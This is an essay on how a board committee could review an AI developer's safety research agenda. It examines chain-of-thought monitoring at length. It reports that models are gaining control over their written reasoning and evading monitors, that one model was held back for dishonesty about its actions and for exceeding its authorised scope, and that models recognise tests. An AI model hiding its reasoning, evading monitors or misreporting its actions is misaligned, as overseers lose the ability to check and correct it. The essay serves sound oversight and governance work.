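OpenAI describes its safety strategy in several documents, mainly Pachocki's essay and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18. In the second, OpenAI is fairly candid about which claims depend on unfinished research. It writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. In the small safety case, A is weak and C is doubtful, so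 the case depends heavily on B. However, OpenAI has found that its newest models are harder to monitor.

The strategy covers decisions about models in more detail than decisions about research. A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on staying within the scope that users had authorised. There is no comparable public account of a research line that OpenAI would expand or close after a bad result.

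More recently, OpenAI has proposed capability limits that could serve as deadlines. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass one. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on monitorability. This could work better than a calendar date, because research on monitoring has to keep up with the models. But OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A committee that used such a limit as a deadline would need someone independent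 to judge when the company was close to it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, is closer to the record the committee needs. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include tracking whether models recognise tests, setting thresholds that block a run, and preventing automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

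OpenAI's guidelines also call for written dissents, including "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a training run has gone wrong and explain why. The committee should ask for these dissents first, because they are the part of a safety case most likely to name a missing research line. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. thezvi would like the board to have a veto too. He thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about enumerating risks, presumably because a list can't include a risk that nobody has thought of. Working backwards from a claim reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

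Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is better on dates. The May 2026 version gives every goal a target date and explains most of the goals by the risk they address. In it, Anthropic said that AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. A director can compare that date with the July 1, 2027 target for "leveling up across the board", Anthropic's effort to harden its internal systems against theft and sabotage. Anthropic left this effort out of the list of goals it expected to achieve in time, so the protection might arrive months after the capability that makes it most necessary. Anthropic may have a good answer, such as doing the most important fixes first, and the directors can check because they see the unredacted roadmap.

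The roadmap is weaker on what happens if Anthropic misses a goal. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company commits to "pursue" the relevant goals once its models reach its threshold for automated research. It could do so for years without achieving them, and the roadmap doesn't say that missing one would delay a model.

Anthropic makes its claims about safety mainly in its Risk Reports, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced together with the roadmap. The reports come out every three to six months and cover a model's capabilities, the threats it could pose and the measures against them, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. In the roadmap, Anthropic summarises one conclusion, that its alignment assessments and monitoring are good enough to show that today's models are very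 unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage, although it doesn't rule this out. A conclusion like this is the top-level claim of a safety case. If Anthropic added a note under each one on which roadmap goals would keep it true for the next model, its board would have much of what it needs to review the agenda.

Google DeepMind's main statement is a long research paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, it proposes looking for dangerous capabilities early, then using security, access restrictions, monitoring and changes to the model itself to keep them from people who would do harm. It explains its assumptions at some length, including that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. It also outlines how the parts could be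 combined into safety cases. The paper describes an approach rather than a management plan, so it doesn't specify staffing, deadlines or consequences for failure.

| Field | OpenAI's strategy | OpenAI's training guidelines | Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports | Google DeepMind's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Filled | Filled | Filled | Filled |
| Claim supported | Partly | Filled, for a training run | Partly, since the reports make claims but the goals aren't tied to them | Partly, as an outline |
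| Assumption | Partly | Partly, through dissents and remaining risks | Partly | Filled |
| People and computing power | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Date needed | A capability limit, so far only proposed | Before a run continues | Filled | Blank |
| Result that counts as failure | Blank for research | Partly, through blocking thresholds | Mostly blank | Blank |
| Decision that changes | Filled for models, blank for research | Filled, for a training run | Mostly blank | Blank |

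The row on people and computing power is blank for all three companies. Although they have commercial reasons to keep these numbers from rivals, they have no good reason to withhold them from their own directors. Management could fill in this row faster than any other, so the committee should ask for it first.

### Research with no predictable result

Researchers will object that the record suits engineering better than discovery. Nobody could have said in advance what the first work on interpretability would find, and a team that has to state its result in advance may avoid questions whose answers it can't guess. Anthropic's "moonshot" security projects, which explore ambitious and possibly unconventional ideas, show that the worry is reasonable. By May 2026, early discussions had left Anthropic sceptical that one of those ideas, isolated networks, would be feasible within one or two years.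 That was useful to learn, but it would have looked like a failure if the record had promised an isolated network.

The committee could let management treat part of the agenda, perhaps 20%, as exploratory, with lighter reporting. For each line of research in this share, management would state only the question, the people and computing power assigned, and a date on which someone will decide whether to continue. The team would then explain what it had learned, and it would be acceptable to conclude that the idea won't work.

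Management might be tempted to call everything exploratory. A rule that no safety case may rely on an exploratory line of research would limit this. If the company wants to tell its directors that monitors that read a model's internal activity will make the next training run safe, its research on those monitors needs a full record with a date and a definition of failure. The 20% is a guess, and a company whose main methods are failing should probably explore more.

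### Easy milestones

A second objection is that people who write their own milestones will choose ones they are sure to meet. Anthropic announced on April 2, 2026 that it had achieved two roadmap goals. One was to launch the moonshot projects, and it selected two and started work on them. The other was to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and it finished the report and sent it to its leadership. Both goals were very easy to meet, and meeting them did not by itself make anyone safer.

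These goals still had some use. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, and the report contributed to a major effort to change how the company retains data for some future models. A first milestone often has to be small, but the committee should not count it as evidence that a risk has fallen.

Another goal in the same roadmap is much better. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants an internal method of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The company could clearly fail at this, and it doesn't fully control what the method is compared with. But Anthropic would still decide which attacks count and whether its method did better.

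Outsiders could set or check the milestones that matter most. Before a research line starts, the committee's assessor would propose the threshold for success, and the researchers could object in writing if they thought it was the wrong measure. The assessor would also keep some test cases secret so that the team couldn't tune its method to them. For the monitor in the example, these might be 200 sabotage attempts that the monitoring team had never seen. Common tests may also become available. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, but a body that developers create could agree on easy milestones.

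Outside milestones also have drawbacks. An assessor who knows the field less well than the team may choose a target that is easy to measure but unimportant, and secret tests become outdated as models change. It makes sense to use outside milestones only for the few claims on which a training run or release depends, and to let the researchers set the rest.

The committee also has to be careful about how it treats failure. OpenAI's guidelines would hold the managers in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which should encourage them to take safety research seriously. But if people lose bonuses for missing milestones, they will set easier ones. Managers should be marked down for keeping vague records or hiding bad results, but not when a well-designed experiment shows that a method doesn't work.

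## Judging coverage, soundness, resources and timing

Once the committee has a record for each research line, it can review the agenda in four steps. It checks whether the agenda omits an important problem, whether the research could show that a favoured method doesn't work, whether people and computing power go where management says they do, and whether each result will arrive before the company needs it. Lay directors can do part of each step but need an expert for the rest.

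| Step | Question | What a lay director can do | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which important problems is nobody at the company studying? | Ask for a reason for every gap | Judge which gaps matter |
| Soundness | Could the experiments show that the method fails? | Ask for the last bad result, and who outside has repeated the work | Judge whether the experiments test the claim |
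| Resources | Do people and computing power follow the stated priorities? | Compare the plan with actual use | Judge how much a research line needs |
| Timing | Will the result arrive before the company needs it? | Compare two dates | Judge whether the dates are realistic |

Lay directors can often find a problem this way, but they will usually need an expert to tell them how serious it is.

### Borrowing from other research reviews

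Leaders of other organisations have long had to judge research they don't do themselves. The National Research Council's *Best Practices in Assessment of Research and Development Organizations* (2012) is a guide from the US National Academies to reviewing laboratories. It recommends assessing a laboratory's management and the quality and impact of its technical work. It says reviewers should ask which areas the laboratory neglects and which it studies that don't matter to its mission. They should also ask whether management balances short-, medium- and long-term work, and whether it has a process for forecasting technical developments. The last question is especially important for a safety agenda, because its deadlines depend on when new capabilities arrive.

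The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has had outside scientists review its own laboratories since 1956. Under NIH's *Policies and Procedures to Guide Boards of Scientific Counselors* (2017), a board of outside experts reviews every scientist who controls independent resources at least once every four years. Beforehand, the reviewers receive the laboratory's staff list, budget and use of space. They meet each scientist without the Scientific Director, the manager who sets research priorities, and NIH strongly encourages them to interview junior staff too. Their report must be as explicit as possible about which resources should rise, fall or stay the same, and it includes minority views. The Scientific Director replies in writing within six months.

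A developer's committee could copy nearly all of these practices but would have to change the focus. NIH's reviewers mainly judge what a scientist has achieved since the last review, whereas a safety agenda has to address models that don't exist yet. NIH's boards also exist mainly to advise the Scientific Directors, according to NIH's *Boards of Scientific Counselors (BSC)*. The boards can suggest new research directions, but they don't evaluate the leadership of the Scientific Director who chooses between them. A separate outside committee evaluates that every four to six years, under NIH guidelines.

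An agenda review is closer to this second, rarer kind. A committee that copied only the laboratory reviews might learn that every team does excellent work and miss that the company has the wrong teams.

In the 1990s, NIH also asked "blue ribbon" panels to judge whole research programmes, including how well the regular outside reviews worked. Every few years, a safety committee could do something similar by picking a problem that everyone now recognises and having an outsider look up what the committee said about it a year earlier.

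### Coverage

To find gaps in the agenda, the committee needs a list of problems that management didn't write. The broadest is probably the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarise the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It is most useful for checking whether the agenda misses a whole category of risk. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference of researchers in April 2025, sorts a list of research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

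Narrower lists go deeper. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the paper that called such monitoring fragile, set out six questions that researchers would have to answer before anyone could trust it:

1. How should researchers measure monitorability?
2. How monitorable must a model be before a company can rely on the monitor?
3. Which kinds of training reduce monitorability?
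4. Can models hide their reasoning on purpose?
5. Which model designs reduce monitorability?
6. How can researchers build better monitors?

For each listed problem, the committee's staff would mark whether the company is working on it, expects to use somebody else's results, or is leaving it alone. Arb Research's survey of safety teams can help by showing who works on what. Management would then explain why the company isn't studying each problem it has not taken on. A lay director can spot some weak explanations, such as "a university is working on it" when the problem appears only in unreleased models that the university can't use. An expert has to judge whether a problem matters for this company.

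No company should try to work on every problem on a list. If it spread 100 researchers over 60 problems, each problem would get fewer than two people, and most of the researchers would probably achieve very little. A gap may be justified because another problem is more urgent.

Outside lists also have blind spots. Large groups of experts tend to agree on problems that most of them already recognise, so a new problem may take a year or two to appear on a list. The people who write the lists often work for the developers, as many of the 2025 paper's authors did. A narrow list can hide a gap outside its subject. For example, a company could study all six questions about chain-of-thought monitoring and still have nothing to replace it with. The committee should therefore use at least one broad list and ask a critic of the company's approach to write another.

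### Soundness

The committee next asks whether the experiments in each research line could show that its method fails. A lay director can ask the head of the line which result last disappointed the team and what the team changed afterwards. If the team has had no such result for a year, either it has been very lucky or its tests could not have shown the method failing.

The director should also ask whether anyone outside the company has repeated the important experiments. In April 2026, OpenAI made this easier for its work on monitorability by releasing most of its test data and the code for calculating the results (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a check that takes less work. It includes a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate whether a model's written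 reasoning is readable and how much of the real reasoning it contains. The committee's staff could run this check in a few days if management gave them the text.

It takes an expert to judge whether a test measures the right thing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example. Because some models often think about what a test is looking for, OpenAI expected them to behave better in tests than in real use, but it found that they respected warnings more often in real use. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A committee could therefore use this test to compare two models, but not to predict how often either would ignore a warning, a difference few lay directors would notice without help.

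Companies also have reasons not to look for bad news. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI published a study predicting that models would become harder to monitor. Six days later, California's attorney general sued the company and cited the study in his complaint, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state may have a strong case for other reasons, but lawyers at other developers could conclude that it is safer not to publish such research, or not to do it. So a committee should also ask for unpublished results and for studies that researchers proposed but management turned down.

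### Resources and timing

Management can call a problem its top priority and then give it few resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A director could have noticed this without understanding alignment, by asking how much computing power the team had used.

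The committee should ask for actual resource use over the past six months, because a budget shows only what management intended. It should also ask how many people have left each line of research and how long safety experiments wait for chips. Internal auditors can check the answers.

It is much harder to say how many resources a research line ought to get. Some problems need a lot of computing power, and others need one person with a good idea. The National Research Council suggests comparing a laboratory with others that do similar work, but AI developers keep their resource figures secret. An assessor who has worked with several companies may at least know whether a figure is unusual.

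The timing step depends on a forecast of when a model will have the dangerous capability, because that date determines when the company needs the result. Someone outside the team should make the forecast, since the team benefits from a late date. These forecasts usually give a wide range, and if a failure would be severe, the committee should plan for the early end.

The table below shows both steps for an invented developer with 100 safety researchers.

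| Research line | People | Share of safety computing power | Result due in | Company needs it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 40 | 45% | 6 months | 9 months |
| Preventing misuse by customers | 25 | 30% | 8 months | 12 months |
| Tests that models don't recognise | 18 | 15% | 10 months | 11 months |
| Monitors that read internal activity | 12 | 8% | 15 months | 16 months |
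| Behaviour of large groups of agents | 5 | 2% | 24 months | 9 months |

The research on groups of agents has the fewest people and will finish 15 months too late. Chain-of-thought monitoring has eight times as many people and will finish with three months to spare.

One possible remedy is to move people from the monitoring team to the agents team. The agents team's work would take its five people 24 months, or 120 person-months, so finishing it in nine months would take about 14 people. The monitoring team has 240 person-months of work left. If it took nine months instead of six, it would need only 27 of its 40 people and could lend the other 13. The agents team would then have 18 people and 162 person-months, which leaves about a quarter of its time for training the newcomers and coordinating a larger group.

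An expert might still reject this plan. The team may be waiting for a model that can run thousands of agents at once, which more people wouldn't make arrive sooner, or the researchers who build monitors may know nothing about groups of agents. Management might then have to postpone using large groups of agents, which would change the date in the last column instead. The directors can insist that management address the gap, but they can't tell from the table which solution is best.

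The table can also be badly misleading about lines that look healthy. Suppose the 40 people working on chain-of-thought monitoring wrongly assume that the next model will write down its reasoning as fully as the current one. They could meet every milestone on time and still produce a monitor with very little to read. The company would then need its other monitors, which read internal activity, in nine months rather than 16, and the 12 people working on them would finish six months late. Until then, the company would have no good monitor of either kind, although both lines looked fine in the table.

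The dates in the table's fourth column come from the teams, who may be too optimistic. The table would also have no row for a sixth problem that nobody is studying. The committee therefore needs the coverage and soundness steps even when all the dates look good.

### What a committee could have known about monitoring

OpenAI's reliance on reading its models' reasoning is a useful real example because the company and its critics published so much about it before and after the decline in GPT-6 Astra.

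In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues described several ways developers might lose monitorability. Much more reinforcement learning could make the written reasoning drift away from readable language. Directly rewarding or punishing the reasoning could make it less honest, as could indirect pressure from other parts of training. New designs might let models think without writing their reasoning down. They recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

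That October, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) added that significant technical work remained before anyone could base a robust safety case on such monitoring. The paper linked its assumptions to prediction markets, where a committee could have followed, for free, people's bets on whether those assumptions would hold.

OpenAI's own results were reassuring at first. In December 2025, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests and reported that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable" and that two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs hadn't materially reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, for which it had asked 13 models to follow instructions about how they wrote their reasoning. None of the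 leading models managed this more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI called the measure an early warning sign and promised to report it for future models.

The warning sign soon appeared in OpenAI's figures for reasoning of medium length, which Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The March figure may not be directly comparable, but the rise between the three models is very large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also warned in May 2026 that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade (*Technical primer*, 2026).

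In November, Pachocki and 14 co-authors published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines the causes. They found that better base models and some design changes let a model do more without writing down its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give it more control over the reasoning it does write down. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

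OpenAI's coverage is fairly good, with published work on five of the six questions from the 2025 paper. The exception is how monitorable a model must be before a company can rely on the monitor. Neither the December study nor the March one set a threshold, and in December OpenAI asked researchers across the industry to help determine whether companies could rely on monitoring that heavily. A lay director could have found this gap by checking OpenAI's publications against the six questions. The lack of a ready replacement for monitoring would have been harder to find that way, because all six questions are about monitoring itself.

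On soundness, the research could produce bad news, since it did. The reassuring studies had weaknesses that a lay director could have noticed, because OpenAI disclosed them. The company warned that its two reinforcement learning runs were only two data points and that much larger runs might have a different effect. In the March study, larger models had more control over their reasoning, and OpenAI said it didn't yet understand why control was so low. This should have been a reason for caution, because OpenAI planned to build larger models.

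An expert would have been more useful for interpreting two results that seem to conflict. In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had reduced a small open model's control over its reasoning by a factor of more than ten. In November, Pachocki and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both results may be right, because they come from different models and training methods. But a committee would have been wrong to conclude from the first result that more training would help.

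Outside checks have been difficult. In one simulation, AISI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, review records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or an explanation for the result, and a lay director could have asked for both. OpenAI had also temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI said made its tests less effective and harder to compare.

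OpenAI hasn't published how many staff or how much computing power it devotes to this research, so only the committee can do the resources step. OpenAI's December study found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can nearly match a larger one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing power a "monitorability tax". Directors could ask how much this extra computing power would cost for the company's riskiest internal work until a replacement is ready.

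Timing was the weakest part. Astra came out 14 months after the warning in the 2025 paper, and OpenAI published its study of the causes two months after that. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the autumn, the company reported that the new model was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to fix the problem. That may be too harsh, because the company is studying other methods, including monitors that read internal activity. But Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that making such monitors practical would need further breakthroughs, so nobody could safely assume they would be ready in time. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring very probably won't be able to do its current job in a year.

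The company may also need a replacement earlier than the release dates suggest. TRT Haber's *Axios*, a Turkish summary of Axios reporting, relays unnamed sources' claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have much more advanced unreleased models that they struggle to control. If so, the committee should date each model from the day staff first use it internally.

A committee could therefore have known in July 2025, from OpenAI's own chief scientist among others, that the developer's main method of checking alignment might fail and roughly how, but not when. Until well into 2026 the best measurements supported the method, so ordering researchers to abandon it in January 2026 would have gone against the evidence.

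At that point, the committee could reasonably have asked for a date by which a replacement would be ready and a trigger for moving people to it. A hypothetical trigger would be any OpenAI model gaining control over its reasoning in more than 10% of cases, which Sol would have met. If OpenAI measured Sol when it came out, as it had promised to do for new models, the committee would have heard before Astra's release. By the time the dismissed researchers wrote to the committee in October that monitorability was degrading, OpenAI had already said so publicly.

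Later evidence has made the choice less clear. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its answer. This improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. If it works on the largest models, a committee that had moved everyone to a replacement would have made a mistake. But the method trains the written reasoning directly, which OpenAI has committed not to do with its frontier models. Bakker and Anwar argue that their method avoids training against a monitor, since it doesn't use one. A lay director can see the tension between this result and OpenAI's commitment, but needs an expert to judge whether the commitment should change.

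### When AI does the research

All these dates become less reliable as AI models take over more of the research. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted it might have the capabilities to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. He thinks there could be more progress in algorithms within six months of full automation than in the near-decade since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anthropic said in its roadmap that something similar could happen as soon as early 2027. In the autumn, according to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

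These are forecasts by companies that profit from the technology, and full automation may take much longer. But partial automation is enough to disrupt a research schedule. In the invented portfolio, suppose AI doubles the speed at which the company improves its models but speeds up safety research by only 20%. The company then needs its chain-of-thought monitor in 4.5 months instead of nine, and the team will finish in five instead of six. The project in the best shape in the table would now be half a month late. The research on groups of agents would take 20 months and be more than 15 months late.

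There is some reason to expect safety research to lag like this. A computer can often check automatically whether a model has become better at mathematics or programming, while people may still have to judge whether a monitor would catch a model that behaves well in tests. But if AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally, a line of safety research that was on time would stay on time, so the committee should ask management to estimate the two speeds separately.

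A faster pace also makes the usual review cycle too slow. NIH allows two months for the reviewers' report and up to six months for the written response. If both took the full time allowed, a developer that needed a result in nine months would have about one month left to act. Evaluating research after the fact takes even longer. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight studied which research had contributed to 22 weapons systems. The National Research Council says the study occupied more than 200 people for about six years.

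A safety committee can't hold a full review every month, so the staff could update the two dates for each research line monthly, which takes little time, and tell the directors when the order of the dates changes. The committee could keep doing all four steps every six months, with an extra review before each large training run and before staff first use a much more capable model. Management should respond to an urgent finding within weeks.

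Automation also makes soundness harder to judge. If AI agents design the experiments, run them and write up the results, a team could produce hundreds of studies between two meetings, and most of them might not have been read carefully by anyone. The committee should ask which results a person has checked, and have its assessor repeat a random sample of the studies, preferably with another company's models. These checks matter most for research on monitoring, where a model that is hard to oversee may be producing the evidence about whether people can oversee it.

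## How much weight outside reviewers deserve

Every step of an agenda review leaves something for an expert to judge, such as whether a gap matters or a deadline is realistic, and the committee has to decide how far to believe the expert. Experts often disagree about the same research, so a single opinion can depend heavily on whom the committee asked. Even when experts agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

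### How often experts agree

Some of the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers had two committees independently review a random tenth of the submitted papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 203 of 882 papers (23%) in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

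Some of this disagreement was mild. In 2021 the organisers surveyed the people who had overseen the split papers, who called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The experiment wasn't perfect, because some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that already liked their paper.

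Experts seem to be better at recognising weak research than at choosing between good projects. Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores had somewhat more citations (a correlation of 0.22). Among accepted papers, scores had no significant relationship with citations (0.05), though citations are an imperfect measure of quality. In 2021, one of the conference's committees picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common.

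Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund roughly four in five of the poorer applications, but only about a third of the best. More expert pairs agreed no more often.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They copied NIH's review process, had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications, and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. Pier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

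This finding is easy to overinterpret because the study used only applications good enough for NIH to fund eventually. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) warn that when a study covers only the best proposals, reviewers can appear not to agree at all even if they agree moderately well over the full range. Across 72 applications of all standards, Erosheva and colleagues put the reliability of a single reviewer at around 0.4, on a scale where 1 means that scores differ only because the applications do.

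A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers, so replacing the harshest ones wouldn't have helped much. Using figures from earlier studies, Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that a funder would need six to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

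Reviewers do sometimes agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications to a large European Union research programme. But a committee that asks one expert about its company's agenda should assume that an equally good one might well have answered differently.

### Research that is new or close to home

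In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that experts at an American medical school were harder on proposals in their own field, contrary to what directors might expect. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease to 142 accomplished researchers, who each scored 15 of them from 1 to 10. Some reviewers worked on the disease and others had no connection with it. They didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

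In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those furthest away. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers think experts notice more in a proposal, and that much of what only they notice is problems. The pattern didn't fit the idea that reviewers were protecting their own interests. The closest experts may also have been right, since their ranking seemed more meaningful than that of larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals.

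Novelty also affected scores. The study measured it by how many pairs of subject keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth scored markedly lower. This finding is less certain than the one about closeness, because an experimenter can't make a proposal more novel without changing other things about it, and very novel proposals may be worse on average.

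Suppose an interpretability researcher gives a developer's interpretability work 5 out of 10 and its work on groups of agents 6. The lower mark may only reflect that she knows interpretability better. To compare the two research lines, the committee would need reviewers who are about equally familiar with both. It should be even more careful with marks for research that has no precedent. Average marks will probably favour established work like chain-of-thought monitoring, so when an unusual idea gets a low mark, the committee should ask for the specific objections.

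### From one paper to a whole agenda

None of these studies looked at a company's research agenda, which is harder to judge than a paper. A reviewer can read all of a paper, including its results, but much of an agenda is work not yet done, and its worst fault may be a missing project. If the company's researchers are competent, reviewers will mostly be choosing between decent projects, where the studies found the least agreement.

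A chance error by reviewers also matters more to a board committee than to a conference, because a developer has only one agenda, while a conference that wrongly rejects one paper still has thousands of others. NeurIPS could at least count citations afterwards to check its reviewers' judgments, but a committee rarely learns what would have happened if the company had studied different problems.

A committee, however, can question a reviewer for hours and check what she says, and it doesn't have to reduce her opinion to a single score.

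In the part of the NeurIPS experiment most like a search for gaps, reviewers could flag papers that raised possible ethical problems. For the 2021 papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Two people who look for gaps in an agenda will probably also produce different lists, which the board committee can simply combine.

The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many gaps both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds eight gaps and the second finds six, including four that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first one's gaps, so if her six are also half of all the gaps, there are about 12 in total. The two lists contain ten different gaps, so about two are still missing. This assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all gaps are equally easy to find. If the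 reviewers tend to miss the same gaps, the true number is higher.

A committee should give a lot of weight to a specific flaw that a reviewer can document, and much less to the reviewer's ranking of projects that are all reasonably sound. A general statement that the agenda looks good is the hardest to weigh, though some arithmetic helps.

### What a favourable report is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committee starts with a 30% chance that the agenda has a serious gap, and management then reports that there is none. How reassuring this is depends on how often management would report the same thing if there were a gap. Management might report "no gap" 95% of the time when there is none, and still do so 70% of the time when there is one, because people who wrote an agenda often can't see what they left out.

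Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

**Chance of a gap, given the report = (chance of a gap × chance of the report if there is a gap) ÷ total chance of the report**

The numerator is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. Adding the cases with no gap, which contribute 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665, brings the total chance of the report to 0.875. Dividing 0.21 by 0.875 gives 0.24, so management's good report lowers the chance of a gap only from 30% to 24%.

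Now an independent reviewer also reports no gap. She reports this 90% of the time when there is no gap and only 30% of the time when there is one. When the committee applies the rule again, the chance of a gap falls from 24% to about 9.5%. If she had merely repeated what management said, she would have reported "no gap" whether or not there was one, and the chance would still be 24%.

The committee could then hire a second reviewer of the same quality. If he is independent too, a "no gap" report from him lowers the chance of a gap to about 3.4%. But if he copies the first reviewer half the time and judges for himself the other half, then after her "no gap" report he will also report "no gap" 65% of the time when there is a gap (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30%) and 95% of the time when there isn't (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90%). In that case, his report lowers the chance only to about 6.7%.

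| Who has reported "no gap" | Latest report's chance if there is a gap | Latest report's chance if there is none | Calculation | Chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 70% | 95% | 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) | 24% |
| Management and a reviewer who repeats it | 100% | 100% | 0.24 × 1 ÷ (0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 1) | 24% |
| Management and an independent reviewer | 30% | 90% | 0.24 × 0.30 ÷ (0.24 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.90) | 9.5% |
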